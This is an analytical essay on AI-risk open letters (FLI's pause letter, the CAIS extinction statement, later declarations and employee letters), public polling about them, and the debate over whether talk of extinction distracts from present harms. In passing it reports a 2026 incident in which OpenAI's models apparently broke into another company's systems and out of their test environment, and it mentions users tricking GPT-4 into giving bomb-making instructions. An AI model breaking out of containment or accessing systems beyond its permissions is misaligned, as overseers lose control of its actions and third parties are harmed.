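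The British government's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park two days later, fits the distraction hypothesis better. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness. Grunewald counted this as some evidence of distraction, but thought it weaker than the evidence from the executive order, because an international summit naturally deals with global dangers.

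The organisers similarly argued that existing international processes and national policies were the best way to address bias, misinformation and lost jobs. This argument is less reassuring because Britain's policy paper in March gave its regulators no new powers.

A policy agenda can also include present harms without being framed around them. In a speech during the summit, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, acknowledged this but objected that Harris had still tied policymaking to the idea of "safe AI". Chen was policy director of Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects.

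American states passed laws about present harms throughout this period. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that state legislators introduced 191 bills on AI in 2023, 440% more than in 2022, and enacted 14. Six states limited the use of AI to profile people, and three passed laws on generative AI and deepfakes in political advertising. These numbers are a poor test of the letter's influence, though, because many state legislatures do most of their work in the first half of the year and were already working on bills before March.

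California passed a law on catastrophic AI risk, SB 53, and New York followed with the RAISE Act in December 2025. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the New York law requires large developers to explain how they will check their models for catastrophic risks from misuse or loss of control, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Legislators spent some of their limited time on these risks, but nobody seems to have established whether they would otherwise have spent it on bias or privacy.

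*Regulating AI* (2026), a study of state committees on AI, suggests that present harms competed for attention with AI's benefits rather than with talk of extinction. The committees worried about privacy, misuse, overreliance and lost jobs, but discussed these risks in far less depth than benefits such as chatbots for public services, better medical diagnoses and personalised teaching assistants.

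Narayanan, who had co-written critiques of both the letter and the statement, eventually gave up the distraction hypothesis. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes his response to Hoes and Gilardi's paper, where he admitted he had been "wrong about the distraction argument" and said he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He also wrote that in policy, the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's efforts since the executive order, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

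## How did the public judge the two messages?

In April 2023 about half of American adults supported the letter's call for a pause in AI research, and in June nearly six in ten agreed with the statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to polls by the think tank Rethink Priorities. Neither poll tested the letter's list of dangers, so the results don't show whether people would rather hear about one danger or several. Later experiments address that question somewhat more directly.

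### The April poll on a pause

On 14 April 2023, about two weeks after the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its letter, Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. (The formal write-up, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), gives this date, but an appendix to the online version gives 21 April.) Prolific's users do not represent the country as a whole, so the researchers estimated how opinion varied with traits such as age, income and party, then weighted each group by its share of the population.

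The researchers told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause on certain kinds of AI research, and briefly explained why other technology leaders disagreed. The polling company YouGov had recently asked a similar question in three versions, one of which mentioned more than 1,000 signatories.

| Wording | Support a pause | Oppose a pause |
|---|---|---|
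| YouGov, range across all three versions | 58–61% | 19–23% |
| YouGov, the version with a short statement of opposition | 60% | 21% |
| Rethink Priorities, "some" leaders for and others against | 51% | 25% |

In the Rethink Priorities poll, another 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. The researchers thought their more neutral wording might explain the lower support. The counterargument alone probably doesn't explain it, because YouGov's version with a statement of opposition got about as much support as the other two.

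Supporters of a pause outnumbered opponents in every demographic group that Rethink Priorities examined. Men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose it, but political party made no clear difference. People were more likely to support a pause if they worried about AI, expected it to do more harm than good, or thought it might cause extinction within 50 years.

A belief that extinction was likely can't explain most of the support, though. Only 22% of adults thought extinction from AI within 50 years was at least moderately likely. Even if all of them had supported the pause, they would have made up fewer than half of its supporters. The others may have worried about jobs or false information, or thought that even a slight chance of extinction was enough reason to pause.

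FLI's less dramatic demand for dedicated regulators seems to have had broader appeal. In the same poll, 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 21% did not. But when Monmouth University asked Americans a very similar question in January, only 55% were in favour and 41% were against, so the exact level of support is uncertain.

### The June poll on the statement

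On 2 and 3 June, days after the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published the statement, Rethink Priorities showed the full 22-word text to a new sample of 2,407 American adults. It asked how much they agreed or disagreed with the statement and, separately, how much they supported or opposed it.

| | In favour | Against | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree | 59% | 26% | 12% |
| Support or oppose | 58% | 22% | 18% |

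Other pollsters have since used the same wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement in a July 2023 YouGov poll, but only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. The students' lower agreement is consistent with the June poll, in which disagreement was highest among people aged 18 to 24.

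### Why the polls don't rank the two documents

The statement's 59% support and the letter's 51% are not directly comparable, because respondents judged a policy (a pause) in April and a priority (reducing extinction risk) in June. Someone could consider extinction a global priority and still oppose a pause because it would help China, or want a pause because of lost jobs and find extinction far-fetched. Rethink Priorities warned that people who agreed with the statement might not support specific policies to act on it.

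Which message had more support also depends on the pollster. YouGov's figures for the pause, 58% to 61%, match the support for the statement in June. Rethink Priorities gave respondents a reason to oppose the pause in April, but in June it asked them to judge the signatories' own words.

### Why did some people disagree with the statement?

In a follow-up survey, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the extinction statement and why. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* groups the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed. One answer could include several reasons.

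| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The 23.4% who rejected the idea of extinction were about 80 people, or 7% of everyone in the survey. More people objected to the statement's ranking of AI. Many of them mentioned the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and one wrote that AI is "not nuclear war bad". Others said climate change, which CAIS had left out, should come first. Respondents below the median age were much more likely than older ones to say other problems mattered more (43.3% against 27.8%).

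Lazar, Howard and Narayanan had made similar objections about priority and urgency the day after the statement appeared. Members of the public often expressed them more simply. One concluded that the danger wasn't close because they couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably. Another said they had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later".

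Some of these people might have preferred a longer list of dangers. One who thought the extinction risk overblown was more afraid of governments using AI against their own citizens, and another thought AI needed careful monitoring to prevent "bad effects". A warning that included existing harms might have persuaded people who said AI wasn't a threat yet. But it would have done little to satisfy those who put climate change first, and CAIS could have addressed objections to the comparison with nuclear war by shortening the statement instead.

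The sample was small and the researchers did not weight it to match the population. They also cautioned that people often make up reasons for opinions they already hold. If so, someone who disliked the statement for one reason would still dislike it after CAIS addressed a different one.

### Agreement without much worry

Most people who accept a warning about AI don't seem to worry much about it. In the June poll, Rethink Priorities estimated that 68% of adults worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. Since 59% agreed with the statement, at least 27% of adults must have agreed with it while worrying a little at most.

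Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, the statement and the argument over the letter had little visible effect on public worry. In April, 72% of adults were worried only a little or not at all. The researchers calculated that a randomly chosen adult in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than one in April, where 50% would mean no difference.

In April, worry was linked more strongly to expecting AI to do more harm than good than to expecting it to cause extinction. Elsey and Moss suggested that job loss is easier for people to imagine than extinction, and may feel easier to do something about. They also noted that a question about good and harm may capture every kind of concern at once.

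Estimates of how many people expect extinction depend heavily on the question:

| Survey | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, spring 2023 | AI causes extinction, no time limit | 44% very or somewhat likely |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Extinction from AI within 10 years | 9% moderately likely or more |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Extinction from AI within 50 years | 22% moderately likely or more |
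| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | The most likely cause of extinction | 4% chose AI, 42% nuclear war |
| AIMS, 2023 | "AI is likely to cause human extinction" | 47.9% agreed |

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) describes AIMS, an American survey on AI and morality in which 57.2% agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI. People can believe this and still think AI is dangerous, for example if they expect humans to misuse AI that they control, but some respondents may have been inclined to agree with whatever they read.

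In June, Rethink Priorities asked Americans to estimate the percentage chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26%, but the median was 15% and the most common answer was about 1%. A minority with very high estimates pulled up the average. A typical American who agreed with the statement therefore probably thought extinction was unlikely but still worth preventing.

### Newer polls

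Fear of extinction seems to have grown since 2023. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, in which 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. This is nine points more than in YouGov's 2023 poll, though "destroy humanity" may suggest something broader than extinction. In another 2025 result, 63% thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control, a concern close to the letter's fourth question, about losing control of civilisation.

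The trend in concern about losing control is less clear. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that such concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years, citing the Seismic Foundation, a group that campaigns on AI risk. But Trippenbach and Scala, who both work at Seismic, wrote with colleagues in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that it had held steady at around 60% in various polls. Such a large fall is more likely to be due to a change in the question asked than to people becoming less concerned.

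Recent figures on a pause are harder to find. The closest is from an October 2025 Gallup poll, also cited in the LessWrong post, in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. This is far above the 51% who supported a pause in 2023, but the Gallup question is much easier to agree with. It involves slower development rather than a halt, and it includes data security, which many people want whatever they think of advanced AI.

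Many people use AI despite public concern about it. In the Yahoo News survey, 85% of those who had tried chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, and YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use AI every week.

### Which dangers make people want to act?

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The team wrote 18 messages of similar length, three each on children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages, so each person saw a given message about three times on average.

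Messages about jobs did best and those about children came second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth of six. The three messages about children were the most consistent. Mental health did badly largely because of one message, about a good AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average score was zero, so people picked the other two as best and worst about equally often.

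Because these scores are relative, some theme had to come last even if all 18 messages would have moved people to act. The study had no control group that read nothing, so it can't show how much any message changed people's willingness to act. Participants also didn't have to sign or send anything.

The researchers are open about campaigning to mobilise the public to demand rules on AI, and they believe that existential risk is real. They hope that laws prompted by nearer harms, such as compulsory testing and independent audits, will also help to prevent catastrophes. Their finding therefore suits a strategy they already favoured, though they don't use it to dismiss the risk of extinction. To explain their finding, they suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers nobody has experienced. They acknowledge that they have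 no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI.

They also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when CAIS published its statement but remained very low, while searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until reports in August 2025 about suicides linked to chatbots. This suggests that the statement made few people curious about regulation, although someone worried about AI might easily search for something else.

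A British trial also found extinction the weakest theme. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, in March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms and then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on its index, lost jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The index seems to set the top score at 100, so 14 doesn't mean 14% of readers would act. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence of action than a stated intention.

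Social Change Lab has an interest too. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal on Manifund, it planned to advise campaign groups on their messages. But its results agree with Seismic's about extinction, even though the two groups used different methods in different countries. The results agree less about jobs, which came first in Seismic's American study but well behind the environment in Social Change Lab's British one. Seismic had not tested the environment.

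The LessWrong post, by a technology founder, argues that events outside the laboratory show the same thing. PauseAI, which campaigns against extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures. The comparison is unfair, because attending a protest takes much more time than signing a petition. The post also mentions that the campaign group ControlAI used the extinction message to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures. CAIS, too, was mainly trying to influence experts and leaders, so the message may have succeeded even if it draws few people to protests.

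### One danger or several in the same message?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that compares a warning about one danger with a warning about several, so it is untested whether adding other dangers to a message about extinction dilutes it or gives more people a reason to care. Seismic and Social Change Lab tested dangers against each other, one at a time. Hoes and Gilardi did much the same, and their experiments measured concern rather than willingness to act.

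Other experiments have varied how a warning is written. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a frightening article about existential risk raised readers' sense of danger more than a hopeful or mixed one, but readers found it less credible. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that stories with an identifiable victim raised concern, and that the most compelling was about one victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. Extinction messages may therefore do badly in tests partly because campaigners describe extinction abstractly. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses a set of "Doomsday" articles on severe, large-scale risks only to check whether a single reading session can change people's views.

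Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) is the closest thing to a test of a message like FLI's. In July and August 2026, the research company played scripts to focus groups of conservative and liberal Americans, who turned a dial to show their reactions. The script began with current problems, including jobs, privacy and harm to children, then moved to catastrophes, such as AI threatening humans on its own, and ended with proposals for regulation. FLI's four questions also move from familiar problems to more remote ones.

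In the first round, participants supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, but they were harder to convince of the danger. The script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. This is a problem for the CAIS statement, which offers the public little besides the names of its signatories.

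For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of the July 2026 breach by OpenAI's models. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The company reported that the account made the future dangers seem considerably more plausible to them. But it had also rewritten other parts of the script, such as replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising. No group heard about catastrophe alone, so the tests can't show whether starting with jobs and children made the later warnings more persuasive.

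## What do later open letters add to the comparison?

The pause letter named several dangers and made a specific demand, while the extinction statement named one danger and made no specific demand. Comparing them therefore can't show whether people reacted to the list of dangers or to the demand. Campaigners have since written open letters that combine these features in other ways.

ControlAI's campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, warns only of extinction and calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, is about loss of control and includes a request to the US government. The short text of Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a campaign by popular YouTubers for a global slowdown, warns only of loss of control.

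Other texts combine warnings about several dangers with demands, as the pause letter did. *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), from Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is a letter to eight members of Congress. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists 33 principles that FLI drew up with unions, churches and political activists.

A text that names several dangers but makes no specific demand is harder to find. The closest is the petition in Ekō's *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026), which supports the declaration. Its signers ask governments and companies to protect human dignity, creativity, work and relationships, and to hold AI companies accountable, but don't ask for any particular law.

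| | No specific demand | Specific demand |
|---|---|---|
| **One danger** | The extinction statement (May 2023) | ControlAI's campaign; *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026); Team Human (autumn 2026) |
| **Several dangers** | Ekō's petition (2026), roughly | The pause letter (March 2023); the licensing letter by Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute (October 2023); *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) |

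Ekō's petition is a poor comparison for the extinction statement because Ekō wanted a million signatures from the general public, while the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) approached a few hundred experts and public figures. Nobody seems to have asked experts and company leaders to sign a text that lists dangers but makes no demand. Such a text would be the most direct test of whether fewer people would have signed the CAIS statement if it had named more dangers.

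The table omits some letters because their signatories were not warning about AI. Taylor (2023) reported in July that over 1,370 technologists had signed a letter rejecting the "nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords". In July 2026, according to Willison, Anthropic was notably absent from the signatories of a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

### Short texts with a demand

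The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, looks more like CAIS's statement than like the institute's own pause letter. Its signed part is only 30 words long. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public firmly supports building it.

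The signed sentence doesn't mention any specific danger, so it doesn't fit either row of the table. FLI listed the dangers in a separate paragraph of context, from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to national security risks and extinction. There, FLI also wrote that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many people opposed a rush to superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety had used the same phrase in its 2023 preamble.

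TIME reported that the text was short to attract a broad and diverse set of signatories. Hendrycks gave a similar reason for keeping the extinction statement short, although FLI did not say that the pause letter had been too long. FLI said it started a new campaign because superintelligence might arrive within one or two years. Anthony Aguirre told TIME that people already held the right beliefs but did not feel free to "state their beliefs out loud". Max Tegmark had said much the same about the pause letter.

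More than 700 people had signed the superintelligence statement when FLI announced it. They included Geoffrey Hinton, who was working for Google when the pause letter came out and did not sign it, and Steve Wozniak, who had not signed the extinction statement. Hinton's signature supports the view that his job kept him from signing the pause letter, since the superintelligence statement calls for a prohibition, which is a stronger demand than a six-month pause. Signatories with little connection to AI included Donald Trump's ally Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope, and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

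The heads of the leading AI companies were not among the signatories. TIME found that one serving OpenAI employee, Leo Gao, had signed. FLI's press release for the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), names no company head.

FLI's 2025 statement is useful evidence about the 2023 texts. It copied much of the CAIS statement's format, so length can hardly explain why Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis signed CAIS's text but not this one. Its demand for a prohibition is a better explanation. However, the executives had more to lose from a prohibition than from the six-month pause proposed in 2023. Altman had described OpenAI as a "superintelligence research company", so a prohibition would have stopped it from pursuing its main goal.

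The superintelligence statement also drew more public support than the pause letter. FLI reported over 15,000 signatures on the first day in its newsletter and counted 134,015 by August 2026, about four times the letter's total. Brevity may have helped, but so may celebrity signatories, growing worry about AI and help from other campaigners. Ekō, for example, collected 5,000 of the 71,390 signatures in an earlier count.

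Because the signed sentence left out the dangers, journalists could choose their own emphasis. Bloomberg's headline, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), paired a famous name with the demand, as many reports on the pause letter had done with Elon Musk. The Daily Beast put extinction in its headline, although FLI had listed it last. Harrison Dupré's *Steves Unite*, on the technology site Futurism, focused more on the "staggeringly idiosyncratic" mix of signatories.

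The signatories also interpreted the text freely, and some supported it on their own reading, as Bruce Schneier did with the extinction statement. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to AI that would "groom our kids" and make money from advertisements, which has little to do with most definitions of superintelligence. Stuart Russell wrote that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a requirement for adequate safety measures. The text does use the word "prohibition", though it sets conditions for ending it.

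CAIS kept policies out of its 2023 statement but has since moved towards FLI's approach. In autumn 2026 it promised to deliver Team Human's signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Signatories to the campaign's 24-word text warn that AI is moving "faster than our ability to control it" and call for a global slowdown through international agreements. The campaign lists other dangers in the material around the text, including scams, deepfakes, the copying of artists, surveillance, engineered pandemics and extinction.

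Three of the YouTubers gave reasons for signing that match this wider list better than they match the text itself. Joseph's Machines mentioned the AI models that had broken out of their test environment in July, Lindsay Nikole wanted to protect the environment, and Jenny Hoyos wanted to fight misinformation. Team Human also asks only for a slowdown, which avoids the long list of proposals that Hendrycks disliked.

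The intended audience has also changed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that donors to AI safety had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade, largely on persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Campaigners are now trying to reach the public through online videos. A text meant to attract millions of people may need to mention scams and deepfakes, which a text for experts could omit.

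### Longer lists and wider coalitions

Encode Justice, a youth movement of nearly 900 people, wrote the October 2023 licensing letter with FLI. The two groups began their list of existing problems with algorithmic bias, which FLI had left out of the pause letter, followed by disinformation, the erosion of democracy and lost jobs. They described more dangerous possibilities, such as users tricking GPT-4 into giving bomb-making instructions. They also warned that if AI surpassed people at most tasks, people might lose control of it, "with potentially existential consequences".

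The two organisations rejected what they called the "false choice" between present harms and future catastrophes. They did not mention the pause letter's critics, but this position addresses one of the critics' main complaints. The licensing they demanded addresses another because, unlike a pause in training, it could also reduce present harms. Independent evaluators would check AI systems for discrimination and manipulation as well as for loss of control. A developer could release an advanced system only after showing that it was "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable" and that its potential benefits outweighed its risks.

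Critics had suspected that Altman's proposal for licences would protect large companies. Encode Justice and FLI wanted the public, academics and civil society to help write the rules, and said industry voices should not dominate. But they addressed the letter to Congress and were its only signatories, so it doesn't show whether company leaders, unions or AI ethics researchers would have supported its longer list.

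*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a paper by AI researchers from the same month, also covers both kinds of danger. It says that misinformation and discrimination were already evident, warns of possible extinction, and denies that people have to choose between addressing present and emerging risks. Pieter Abbeel of the University of California, Berkeley, signed the paper although he had not signed earlier open letters. He told TIME that he preferred its cautiously optimistic tone to their more alarming one. Tone is therefore another possible reason for signing, and the table leaves it out.

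Several AI ethics organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, signed a separate AI Now Institute statement. They objected to treating a narrow section of the AI industry as the main experts on risk, because this would concentrate power further. Adding bias to a list of dangers does not answer that objection if the same industry figures still dominate the discussion.

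FLI partly answered it with the Pro-Human AI Declaration. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes how about 90 political, religious and community leaders met in a New Orleans hotel in January 2026 without knowing who else would be there. FLI had invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky of FLI called this "a very deliberate design choice", because she had seen corporate interests dominate other meetings.

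The organisers contrasted the declaration not with the pause letter but with the 2017 Asilomar principles, which Altman, Musk and Hassabis had endorsed. Aguirre told Nguyen that his former colleagues now headed major corporations that were racing each other and had to satisfy shareholders before addressing safety. FLI learned at least as much about whom to invite as about how many dangers to name.

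The declaration's principles cover children, family life, monopolies, privacy, jobs and human control, among other things. The text doesn't contain the word "extinction". One principle repeats the prohibition from the superintelligence statement almost word for word, and others would require an off-switch, labels on realistic AI-generated content, and tests of whether chatbots increase suicidal thoughts. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, FLI's press release, also drew attention to criminal penalties for some executives. (FLI counted 33 principles, as does the current website, but AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) gives 34.)

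Such a long list gives strict readers many reasons not to sign. According to Nguyen, 94% of those in New Orleans approved of even the least popular position in the declaration. If 94% of people accepted each of 33 principles independently of the others, only about 13% would accept all of them. Yet 908 individuals and 313 organisations had signed the declaration by December 2026. People who like one principle probably tend to like the others, and many signatories may have judged the text as a whole. The organisers had also chosen whom to invite, so the 94% is weak evidence of what people in general think.

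The coalition was wider than that of either 2023 text. Its members included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the consumer group Public Citizen. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a prominent critic of the AI industry, also signed, although many people who shared her concerns about corporate power had attacked the pause letter. She may have liked the declaration's principles on monopolies and liability, or that FLI had excluded the industry.

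Randi Weingarten, who leads the teachers' union, helped draft the declaration, although she could not attend the New Orleans meeting. She told Nguyen that her union might have been able to press lawmakers on child safety alone, but that lawmakers would be more nervous if unions, religious groups and politicians from both sides acted together. A longer list was useful here because each group could add its own concern and gain allies for it.

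Even so, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest American union federation, found the list incomplete. It supported "the spirit" of the principles but published a supplement on work and dignity that asked for stronger collective bargaining and copyright protection, among other things. Hendrycks had worried about objections to small details, but the institute objected to what the text left out. FLI initially told journalists that the AFL-CIO itself had signed, and later corrected this.

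Most of the available criticism concerns the coalition's members more than the text. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reported that David Sacks, one of the White House's leading AI policymakers, called the advocacy group Humans First "a censorship power play". Joe Allen, a senior fellow of the group, had attended the New Orleans meeting. Spitfire News also criticised Humans First, for its close ties to Trump's movement. A broad coalition gives opponents more members to attack, and Musk's signature gave them a similar target in 2023.

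### A demand that company leaders could sign

Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had not signed the pause letter, signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing the automation of AI research, but does not ask any company to slow down.

The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, explained that this wording attracted so many people because they could support preparations without deciding whether a slowdown was necessary yet. The letter also uses "pace" instead of "pause" or "shutdown". Its signatories warn that AI might advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", but they do not mention extinction and refer to other dangers only as "emerging risks".

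Nate Soares, who had signed the pause letter although he found its demand too weak, accused the employees of "softpedaling". He suspected that the public would take "emerging risks" to mean problems like the recent security breach, while some signatories meant machines that might replace humanity. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or large chance of destroying civilisation, nobody would begin by praising the bridge's potential. The blogger agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but thought it was justified, because fewer people would have signed a more explicit text.

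Signatories' personal comments support both men's description of the text as ambiguous. Gao, who had also signed the superintelligence statement, wrote that people must coordinate to slow down "to survive". Another OpenAI employee, who writes as viemccoy, was "not in favor of stopping" and looked forward to a future with many superintelligences. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the text called for neither a stop nor a pause, so both could sign.

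Laura Weidinger of Google also signed. She was the lead author of a paper on the ethical and social risks of language models that FLI had cited in the pause letter. In her comment, she objected to a "mindless race" without assurances about governance, safety or the public interest. Her signature shows that a researcher known for work on other harms can support a text about loss of control, though one person can't represent the whole field.

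The organisers had an advantage that FLI lacked in 2023, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed their text. FLI had written its demand for a pause without the companies and then asked them to obey it. The day after the text was published, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* reported that the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI supported the employees' effort.

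The list of names should not be read as a vote of the companies' staff. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) records 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Anonymous signatures show that more people are worried, but they are less useful to a colleague who wants to know who agrees. According to a count quoted by thezvi, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind division. Senior researchers were more likely to sign than staff overall.

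Some journalists missed the distinction between slowing down and preparing to do so. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that the signatories had urged the government to slow AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* was more accurate. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) described the letter's language as careful and "slightly vague". Journalists had also read a specific proposal into the extinction statement, which suggests that cautious wording does not reliably prevent dramatic headlines.

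The table's single column of demands does not show how much *Pacing the Frontier* and the superintelligence statement differ. In *Pacing the Frontier*, employees asked a government to develop tools that companies might never have to use, whereas FLI's superintelligence statement sought to prohibit the technology those companies were trying to build. Company leaders evidently could sign a text with a demand, provided that it required little of them or also bound their competitors.

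| | AI company leaders | AI ethics researchers and critics | Unions, religious groups and politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing letter, October 2023 | None | None | None; only Encode Justice and FLI signed |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | None named at the launch | None prominent at the launch | Evangelical leaders, a papal adviser, Bannon, Rice |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft | Meredith Whittaker | Teachers' and actors' unions, Christian groups, Bannon, Rice |
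| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Amodei and several chief scientists | Laura Weidinger | None; the text was for company employees |

Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, is an exception to the idea that strong demands deter company leaders from signing. The declaration he signed contains a prohibition on superintelligence, strict liability rules and possible criminal penalties for executives. FLI did not mention him in its March press release, so he may have signed later. One executive's signature is not enough to show that the longer list of dangers made those demands acceptable.

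### Changes in AI and politics since 2023

Loss of control was largely a prediction when FLI wrote the pause letter. By the time the employees published their text, OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems. Several signatories cited recent events or the speed of progress. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had spent three years evaluating what AI could do, called the latest pace of progress "a shock". People who thought the pause letter premature in 2023 might have signed it in 2026.

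Company leaders' public positions had shifted too. Team Human's organisers wrote in autumn 2026 that the heads of all four leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown. An executive who signs a demand now may be responding to its wording or may have changed their mind about AI. It is unclear from the later texts which explanation is right, because nobody asked the executives to sign the 2023 wording again.

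Aguirre told Nguyen in early 2026 that the Trump administration was backing the AI companies and wanted to keep them unrestrained. But by July, Nolan reported, the administration had suspended two of Anthropic's models for several weeks and forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Companies that already faced unpredictable restrictions may have had more reason to ask for an international system with common rules than they did in March 2023, when the alternative to FLI's pause was mostly to carry on as before.

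Unions and religious groups also had more direct experience of AI by 2026. Nguyen said the organisations in New Orleans were already facing disruption and were tired of technology companies dismissing their concerns. FLI had spent months talking to some of them, and its declaration included their demands. CAIS and FLI made no comparable effort to recruit such groups in spring 2023, so the groups' absence from the earlier lists is weak evidence of whether they would have preferred a text about one danger or several.
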